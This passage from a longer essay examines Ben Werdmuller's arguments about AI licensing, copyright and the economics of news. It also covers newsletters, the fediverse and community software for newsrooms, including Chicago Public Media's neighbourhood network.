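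That ruling didn't settle the law. *Shadow Derivatives*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, notes that a federal judge in Delaware rejected fair use for AI training and that The New York Times's case against OpenAI is still undecided.

Werdmuller's distinctions also leave out chatbots that open a newly published article and summarise it, which is the use that most directly replaces a visit to a news site. A chatbot doing this isn't training on the article, reproducing it or using a pirated copy. Copyright may offer little help, because it protects a reporter's wording but not the facts she found. Creative Commons' *How to keep the internet human* (2026) argues that machines mostly use copyrighted works for the facts and ideas in them, and that copyright's weakness is now a bigger problem for the commons than its strength.

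### A deal for the people who do the writing

Werdmuller doubts that a victory for newspapers would do much for journalists, most of whom don't own their work. Licensing money goes to companies; Tobitt reports, for example, that Meta will pay News Corp up to $50 million a year. Werdmuller says that after the Anthropic settlement many publishers kept money that should have gone to authors, even when the rights had returned to those authors. He wants a new deal for creators that covers contracts, licensing systems and the law.

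Werdmuller looks to unions to negotiate contracts on AI. The Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 and won a rule that studios can't use AI to dilute writers' pay. Its 2026 contract also requires studios to give written notice when they plan to train a model on writers' work, and adds a right to discuss compensation. Most creative workers don't have a union like this, and he thinks more of them should.

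For licensing, Werdmuller points to Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which he compares to ASCAP, which collects royalties for American songwriters. Reuters Institute describes RSL as a standard for machine-readable licence terms, together with an organisation that manages rights collectively. This could help small publishers, since most can't afford a lawsuit or a deal of their own, as Columbia Journalism Review points out. Vox Media, BuzzFeed and USA Today Co. have joined. Werdmuller notes that no major AI company has agreed to comply, and that if Reddit used the system, the money would probably go to Reddit rather than to the people who wrote the posts.

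Werdmuller wants the law to stop publishers from keeping all the licensing income, and suggests the European Union's copyright directive as a model. AI companies would have to disclose what they train on and how, and they couldn't use stolen material. He also wants rules that take account of how much content AI can now produce from other people's work, but he doesn't say what those rules should require.

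The licensing plan conflicts with his worry about enclosure. If courts decide that training on public web pages is fair use, AI companies won't need a licence for it. Unless legislators change the law, publishers will only be able to make them pay by blocking those that refuse. Tech Policy Press' *Abundance vs Scarcity* objects on similar grounds to systems that charge for each crawl, arguing that they favour large organisations with bargaining power and leave smaller publishers and researchers worse off.

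### Was there ever a bargain?

Macpherson and Tumadóttir want to change the economics of the web so that publishers have less reason to close their sites. As Werdmuller summarises their position, they accept training as fair use, want to protect scraping in the public interest, and oppose anti-bot laws that ignore that interest. They think a solution may combine public policy with new ways of governing data.

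Werdmuller says everyone in news should read the article, but he asks what its proposal means in practice and who, apart from the public, would gain from it. He writes that without a concrete answer, "publishers will keep blocking, and AI vendors will keep ...", though he doesn't offer one either. His September proposals are more specific, but they mainly cover sharing money fairly with creators and would do little to keep pages open.

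Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, rejects the idea that AI companies broke a bargain. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Downes (2026) argues that there never was one, because most people online are "just talking to each other". He thinks a formal agreement would favour institutions and bury everyone else in legal language. He had made a related objection to Werdmuller's post on the lawsuits in *Two more newsrooms are suing OpenAI. It's complicated* (Downes, 2026), saying that much, perhaps most, of what AI reads came from people writing for free. He adds that journalists also use other people's words and experiences without paying for them, and that nobody accuses a photographer of stealing an accident scene.

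Downes is right that a system of payments to publishers would miss most of the people whose writing AI companies use, as Werdmuller concedes with his Reddit example. The comparison with journalists is weaker, because a photograph of an accident takes nothing from the people in it, while a summary of an article can take away a reader who would have paid for it. Downes also claims that enclosure is a natural response only for those whose business already depended on it. But bots can slow a website down or knock it offline, which gives a volunteer with a small server a reason to block them too. TollBit counted one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits at the end of 2025, up from one in 200 at the start of the year.

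The EFF acknowledges this strain on websites but defends open scraping. In an article that Techdirt republished in June 2026, the EFF's Tori Noble points out that journalists scrape sites to investigate discrimination, the Internet Archive does it to preserve old pages, and shoppers rely on it to compare prices. She objects to two projects at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. One would let publishers state in robots.txt that they don't want AI companies to use their pages, and some countries could make those statements legally binding. The other would give bots a cryptographic identity, so a site could admit only those on an approved list. That would make a licensing system much easier to enforce, but Noble warns that sites could also use it to shut out competitors, critics and researchers who can't pay. She calls many of publishers' economic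 fears understandable but doesn't suggest another way for them to fund their reporting.

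## Why he wants publishers to own their sites and build on open protocols

A newspaper with 50,000 Instagram followers can't take them along if it leaves. Instagram holds the list, so the paper has to rebuild its audience somewhere else. In *Dispatches from the media apocalypse*, Werdmuller writes that services like this have "no audience portability", which is why their owners have so much supplier power over newsrooms.

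Email, podcasts and websites run on open protocols, so a publisher can replace a provider that treats it badly. A newsroom that is in a dispute with its newsletter company can export its subscribers' addresses and email them through a competitor the next day. A podcast can move to a new host and keep its listeners, and a website can move and keep its address. Werdmuller considered these channels safer than closed platforms, provided enough readers wanted to get their news that way.

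Werdmuller concluded that newsrooms must own their digital presence outright and prefer open protocols to proprietary systems. He had already written in 2022 that every publisher should own its platform and its code. He said a publisher on someone else's proprietary platform is "subject to their business model, not yours".

A publisher can own a site without running a server. Werdmuller pays the company behind Ghost, an open-source publishing tool, to host his site. If he became unhappy with the service, he could move to another host and keep using the same software. In May 2026, he contrasted this with Substack, which lets writers export their subscribers but encourages readers to "follow" writers inside Substack instead. Writers who leave can't take those followers with them.

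Publishers still need staff to run their own sites, and newsrooms have few engineers. The 19th had two besides Werdmuller, and ProPublica had four when he wrote *Dispatches*, while Medium had more than a hundred. Many newsrooms hire agencies to build their sites. Werdmuller admires their work but thinks a newsroom that leaves all its technical thinking to outsiders can't prepare for the next change. He wants newsrooms to include technologists among their senior leaders and run small experiments with clear tests of success.

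### Community instead of audience

In *No, newsrooms don't need to cede control to social media*, written as 2024 approached, Werdmuller argues that publishers have to build both on their own sites and on other companies' platforms. Most people find news through social platforms, so journalists need to be there, posting and replying. But he calls the platforms "unavoidable but also not to be trusted", and expects a publisher's website to outlive all of them.

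In the same post, he asks publishers to say "community" instead of "audience", because "audience" implies a one-way relationship. Suppose a local paper reports that the city is cutting its night buses. If the paper treats its readers as a community, its reporter answers their questions, learns that nurses can no longer get home from late shifts, and writes about that next, rather than the paper just counting how many people read the story.

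Werdmuller believes people trust other people more than they trust brands. He complains that most news sites still look like faceless institutions, with a logo above walls of text, and wants them to feature their journalists prominently. He also thinks hiring journalists who resemble the community matters more than any change in technology. He particularly likes a scheme at The 19th that lets members give time instead of money by helping to promote and share its work.

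He came to see community as a defence against AI too. In *Building trust in the open*, from February 2026, he distinguishes news, which is information, from journalism, which supplies context. He argues that AI can deliver information cheaply but can't build the relationships that make people trust someone's account of what it means.

### What the fediverse could add to email

A newsletter goes straight to its subscribers, but they can't easily discuss it with each other or spread it to strangers. Werdmuller thought a successful fediverse would combine email's direct relationship with readers and social media's conversation and sharing. For example, a reporter might post an investigation from her newsroom's own Mastodon server. One of her followers might repost it to 300 people who have never heard of the newsroom, and some of them might ask her questions. If the newsroom later changes servers,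 its followers can move with it.

He acknowledged in *Dispatches* that the network was small and that Mastodon was less pleasant to use than the old Twitter. Newsrooms also had to work out which server to join, and they had trouble measuring results. Browsers usually send a website the address of the page a visitor came from, but Mastodon blocked that information, so a newsroom could gain readers from the fediverse without knowing it. Werdmuller accepted that managers with little money had "lots of good reasons" to stay away.

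His best evidence for the fediverse is an anecdote about a fundraising appeal that, he writes, brought in more donations there than on every other social network combined. He doesn't name the newsroom, give an amount or make clear whether he means the number of donations or the total raised. The appeal may also have reached an unusually generous group of early users.

He adds that newsrooms see much higher engagement "per capita" on the fediverse, though the total can still be small. For example, if 5% of 2,000 fediverse followers respond to a post, the newsroom hears from 100 people, compared with 400 if 0.2% of 200,000 followers respond on a larger network.

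### AI comes to the inbox

Email was Werdmuller's most practical example of an open protocol, but he no longer thinks publishers can rely on it. In *Dispatches*, he wrote that subscribers were guaranteed to receive a newsletter, but that fewer of them were opening it and Gmail filtered aggressively. A few months later, in *Building the news* (2024), he wrote that newsletters "don't go far enough" and asked what would happen when AI managed everyone's inbox.

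By the end of November 2026, Werdmuller thought email was "a useful interim solution" that could never have been permanent. In *The AI-driven newsletter apocalypse is coming* (2026), he argues that an inbox that reduces ten newsletters to a paragraph does to them what Google's AI Overviews do to articles. He was responding to a *Wall Street Journal* report in which the head of the newsletter company 1440 said it had to make its product so good that people would want to open it. Werdmuller found this pragmatic, but thought it would amount to "surrender" if publishers did nothing else.

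The evidence for a newsletter apocalypse is weak so far. Harper (2026), in *Issue #267* of a newsletter about email, complains that the *Journal* made too much of a one-point drop in the share of newsletters that people open. But some writers are struggling. The journalist Taylor Lorenz, whose newsletter has 97,000 subscribers, says she has lost a third of her paying subscribers in several months and expects AI to put an end to newsletters. Jarvey (2026), in *Peak Newsletter?*, contrasts her view with that of executives at Substack and Beehiiv, who sell newsletter software and think the business is reinventing itself. Newman (2026), in *It's getting harder to sell a newsletter*, says his own paid subscriptions have been flat all year. He blames the economy and people's tiredness with email and subscriptions, rather than AI.

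If Werdmuller is right about inboxes, his argument for open protocols has a gap. Email is an open protocol, but companies have still put AI between writers and readers. A publisher can replace the company that sends its newsletter but not the one that runs a subscriber's inbox. Werdmuller now recommends open social platforms that don't "opaquely get in the way", yet anyone could build a Mastodon or Bluesky app that summarises or hides posts. Readers who disliked it could switch apps and keep following the same people, but email users can switch apps too, and Gmail is still dominant.

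### Elgg, Known and the three questions

In his FediForum talk in October 2025, Werdmuller asked an audience of people who build open social software why anyone else should care about it. He distinguished social media from social networking, two things that people often confuse. Social media is a "town square" where someone can reach a large public, while social networking uses technology to support a community, which may be small and private.

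His example was a group that protects immigrants from deportation without due process. Its core members plan in an encrypted space. They coordinate with churches and mutual aid groups, which have their own private spaces. When they are ready to announce an action or publish a video, they post it on the public fediverse. Werdmuller thinks social networking suits decentralised software because it depends on relationships more than scale. He also warned that the fediverse isn't automatically safer than Facebook, since governments can use an open protocol for surveillance, and that most fediverse software couldn't yet do what his example required.

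He asked builders to answer three questions before they start: who specifically they want to help, why they are the right team, and how they will meet those people's needs better than anything that already exists. "Journalists" is too vague an answer to the first question. He wanted builders to name a newsroom and to have watched its staff at work. In their later interview, Werdmuller and Kramer trace the questions to design thinking, a method that starts by studying the people who will use a product. Werdmuller says that engineers who build something "for everyone" often make it useful for nobody.

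Werdmuller said these questions best predicted which of the roughly 75 companies in Matter's portfolio survived, but he gave no figures to support this. He said the companies that failed fastest had leaders who thought they could invent something amazing because they were clever and had better values.

Werdmuller made the same point with his own two platforms, Elgg and Known. Elgg met a concrete need in higher education before it spread, and it supported a thriving company for years. Known attracted few people beyond those who shared its makers' values. "It was ideological," he said. He had suspected this might happen. In 2015, before Medium bought Known, he posted that he believed in software freedom but didn't think most users knew or cared what it was, and that he was testing this.

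Elgg and Known differed in more than ideology, so comparing them isn't conclusive. Elgg appeared when social networks were new, while Known had to compete with Facebook and Twitter when both were already large. But Werdmuller heard the same thing from newsrooms, whose staff asked how open networks would help their finances and weren't interested in explanations of decentralisation.

This is a reason not to pitch the indieweb to publishers on the principle that they should own their sites. It also makes portability hard to sell. Werdmuller told the builders that "credible exit", the ability to leave a service without losing everything, matters in the long term but won't persuade people to join today. Portability is like insurance, which a newsroom may put off buying even when it badly needs it. An open network therefore has to offer something useful immediately, such as more donations or better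 tips from readers. In May 2026, Werdmuller was still urging fediverse projects to explain their benefits to people who don't care about technical details.

### His proposals in 2026

Werdmuller spent much of 2026 trying to say what those benefits might be. In *Growing the open social web*, written for a FediForum workshop on 2 March, Werdmuller (2026) asked why an alternative to Twitter should succeed now "when we have multiple decades of failed attempts behind us". He wasn't satisfied with projects that amount to a European or Canadian Twitter, because they move power to another country without sharing it. He thought the protocols were valuable "only if we can share ownership of them". He wanted people in Africa, for example, to help define the protocols as well as run servers that follow them, and he asked funders to pay for this work outside the United States and Europe.

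Later that month, he made the case for open protocols to journalists and developers. Sifa ID lists a talk, *A Free Press needs Free Protocols*, that he gave with Joe Germuska at the Atmosphere Conference in Vancouver on 28 March. "Atmosphere" is a name for the services that use the AT Protocol. He also published a white paper, *Building Trust in the Open*, which presents open protocols as "trust infrastructure for journalism" and makes recommendations to newsrooms, technologists and funders.

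Newsrooms often publish callouts, forms that might ask whether a reader's doctor has pushed a particular drug. In June, in *The community-first software era*, Werdmuller suggested opening a temporary online space instead, where patients can talk with the reporters and each other. The newsroom would design each space for one subject and close it when it was no longer useful. He bets that reporters would learn more from a conversation than from a form, and that readers who took part would trust the newsroom more.

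The AT Protocol stores each person's posts in a personal data server, an online store separate from any one app, so the posts and relationships could outlast the temporary space. But developers were still working on support for private data, and without it the design won't suit people who want to discuss their medical history with a reporter but not with the whole internet.

### Chicago's social network

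Werdmuller found a large test of these ideas in Chicago. Chicago Public Media, which runs the radio station WBEZ and the *Chicago Sun-Times*, announced a network of neighbourhood communities at chicago.com. In a July post, *Communities will build trust and loyalty for local public media*, Werdmuller said the plan vindicated the idea that community software could help local journalism regain trust. In August, in *Chicago's social network is a huge bet for news*, he said it excited him more than anything else in social media or news technology that year.

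The network uses Roundabout, a platform from New_ Public, the non-profit whose interviewer calls Werdmuller "a great friend". Local reporters can join the neighbourhood discussions to answer questions and learn what they should cover. Residents who don't come for the news can still use the site to organise, meet and share information, which fits Werdmuller's advice to begin with a community's needs.

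Roundabout runs on the AT Protocol, but the Chicago network isn't connected to Bluesky or other services yet. Werdmuller expects it to connect once the protocol properly supports private spaces. He thinks the project is probably the biggest move any media company has made onto the open social web.

If the Chicago network attracts a lot of people soon, it will be because residents find the site useful, and the open protocol will have had little to do with it. Village Media, a Canadian company that Werdmuller cites as a successful comparison, already has 13 local social networks on its own platform, and he doesn't say that it uses open protocols. The protocol's value would become clearer later, if another developer built an app for the Chicago network's members or if members wanted to take their connections elsewhere.

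### Can open protocols replace lost search visits?

Werdmuller thinks open communities can bring in new readers as well as keep existing ones. In *Building trust in the open*, he calls their conversations a "discovery engine". His main example is the *Bristol Cable*, a reader-owned British newspaper. The *Cable* and the Newsmast Foundation, which makes community software for newsrooms, worked on an app that includes a Mastodon-based community for paying members. Someone on another Mastodon server might see a discussion about Bristol's housing, follow the thread back to the *Cable*, visit its site and sign up.

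Werdmuller gives no figures for how many people do this. They would already have to be on a connected network, and the biggest social platforms are closed. The *Cable*'s community is also for people who already pay, so it starts as a way to keep readers.

Search can reach people who have no connection to a newsroom. A parent who asks Google about lead in her city's schools can find an investigation by a paper she has never heard of. On a social network, she will see the story only if it reaches someone she follows or a feed she reads. Open protocols are therefore a poor substitute for search, though they could recover some of the readers who once came from Facebook and Twitter, particularly since, as Werdmuller points out, open networks don't suppress links to journalism.

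His June proposal would help even less with discovery. He writes that the temporary spaces "probably shouldn't be federated", meaning their conversations shouldn't appear on other services, because they would lose much of their meaning out of context. That may help people speak freely, but it also keeps strangers from finding the discussion. A newsroom that wanted new readers would also need public conversations.

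Splitting the open social web between several protocols also makes discovery harder. A New Social, where Werdmuller is a board member, makes a tool called Bridgy to connect them. Bridgy grew from 2,000 users to almost 150,000, according to a post he recommended in May. The organisation also cut its monthly cost per active user from 15 cents to about three.

### Moderation, spam and convenience

The web developer Bjarnason (2020), in *protocols not platforms*, objected that programmers had never stopped inventing protocols, and that protocols "won't solve anything because they haven't solved anything". Email and podcasts are counterexamples. The complaint is fairer for social networks, and Werdmuller comes close to conceding it in his remark about decades of failure.

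A protocol can specify how a post travels between servers, but someone still has to decide what to do when the post contains a threat. A newsroom that hosts a community takes on that work, possibly with two engineers and no moderators. Spam is also hard to stop on a network that anyone can join, because a spammer whose server gets blocked can set up another. Charging for membership helps, since replacing a banned account then costs money, but a fee also excludes some of the people Werdmuller most wants journalism to serve. Roundabout relies partly on rules and design. It bans the "suspicious person" posts that the neighbourhood network Nextdoor became notorious for, and puts conversations ahead of personal profiles.

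Convenience may be an even bigger obstacle. A neighbourhood group on WhatsApp works because everyone already has the app. To move, each member has to install something, open an account and remember to check it. In his FediForum talk, Werdmuller asked builders what keeps people on WhatsApp despite the risk of surveillance.

The easier options may also offer less independence. In *The open social web is the future of the internet*, Werdmuller (2024) told newcomers that some people find Bluesky easier to use than the fediverse, but that one company largely controls it. Running a server gives a group more control, but it takes skills that many people don't have. In 2016, he acknowledged that vulnerable people might not know HTML, "let alone coding, server admin, command lines, configuration".

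Closed platforms, however, can become less convenient overnight. Twitter once welcomed outside developers, but one company always controlled the service. In September 2026, Twitter's successor, X, shut down Nitter and Xcancel, two tools for reading posts without using X, according to Masnick and Beadon's *open protocols* page on Techdirt. Mike Masnick, who wrote the report, sits on Bluesky's board.

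### Could AI help the open web?

Some supporters of the open web welcome AI. Manton Reece, who founded the blogging service Micro.blog, argued in March 2025 that people can favour both. Masnick went further in 2026, arguing that AI could help people take the web back.

In *The community-first software era*, Werdmuller imagines newsroom staff describing a temporary community in ordinary language and having AI assemble it from existing parts, such as open protocols for identity and outside services for safety. A newsroom with two engineers could then build things that it can't afford now. He says his proposal doesn't depend on AI, though, and warns that organisations that let AI write whole tools without experts will end up with insecure software that nobody knows how to maintain. He compares his alternative to Duplo, the large Lego bricks for small children, because experts would make the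 pieces and everyone else would only have to fit them together.

This would make a community site cheaper to build, but it would do much less to reduce the cost of moderating one or to make it easier to persuade people to join. Werdmuller hopes people will want to join. In his May newsletter, he accepts that AI companies will dominate how people learn about the world, but thinks they may not dominate how people connect with each other. He sees that as the opening for newsrooms and for the people who build open social software.
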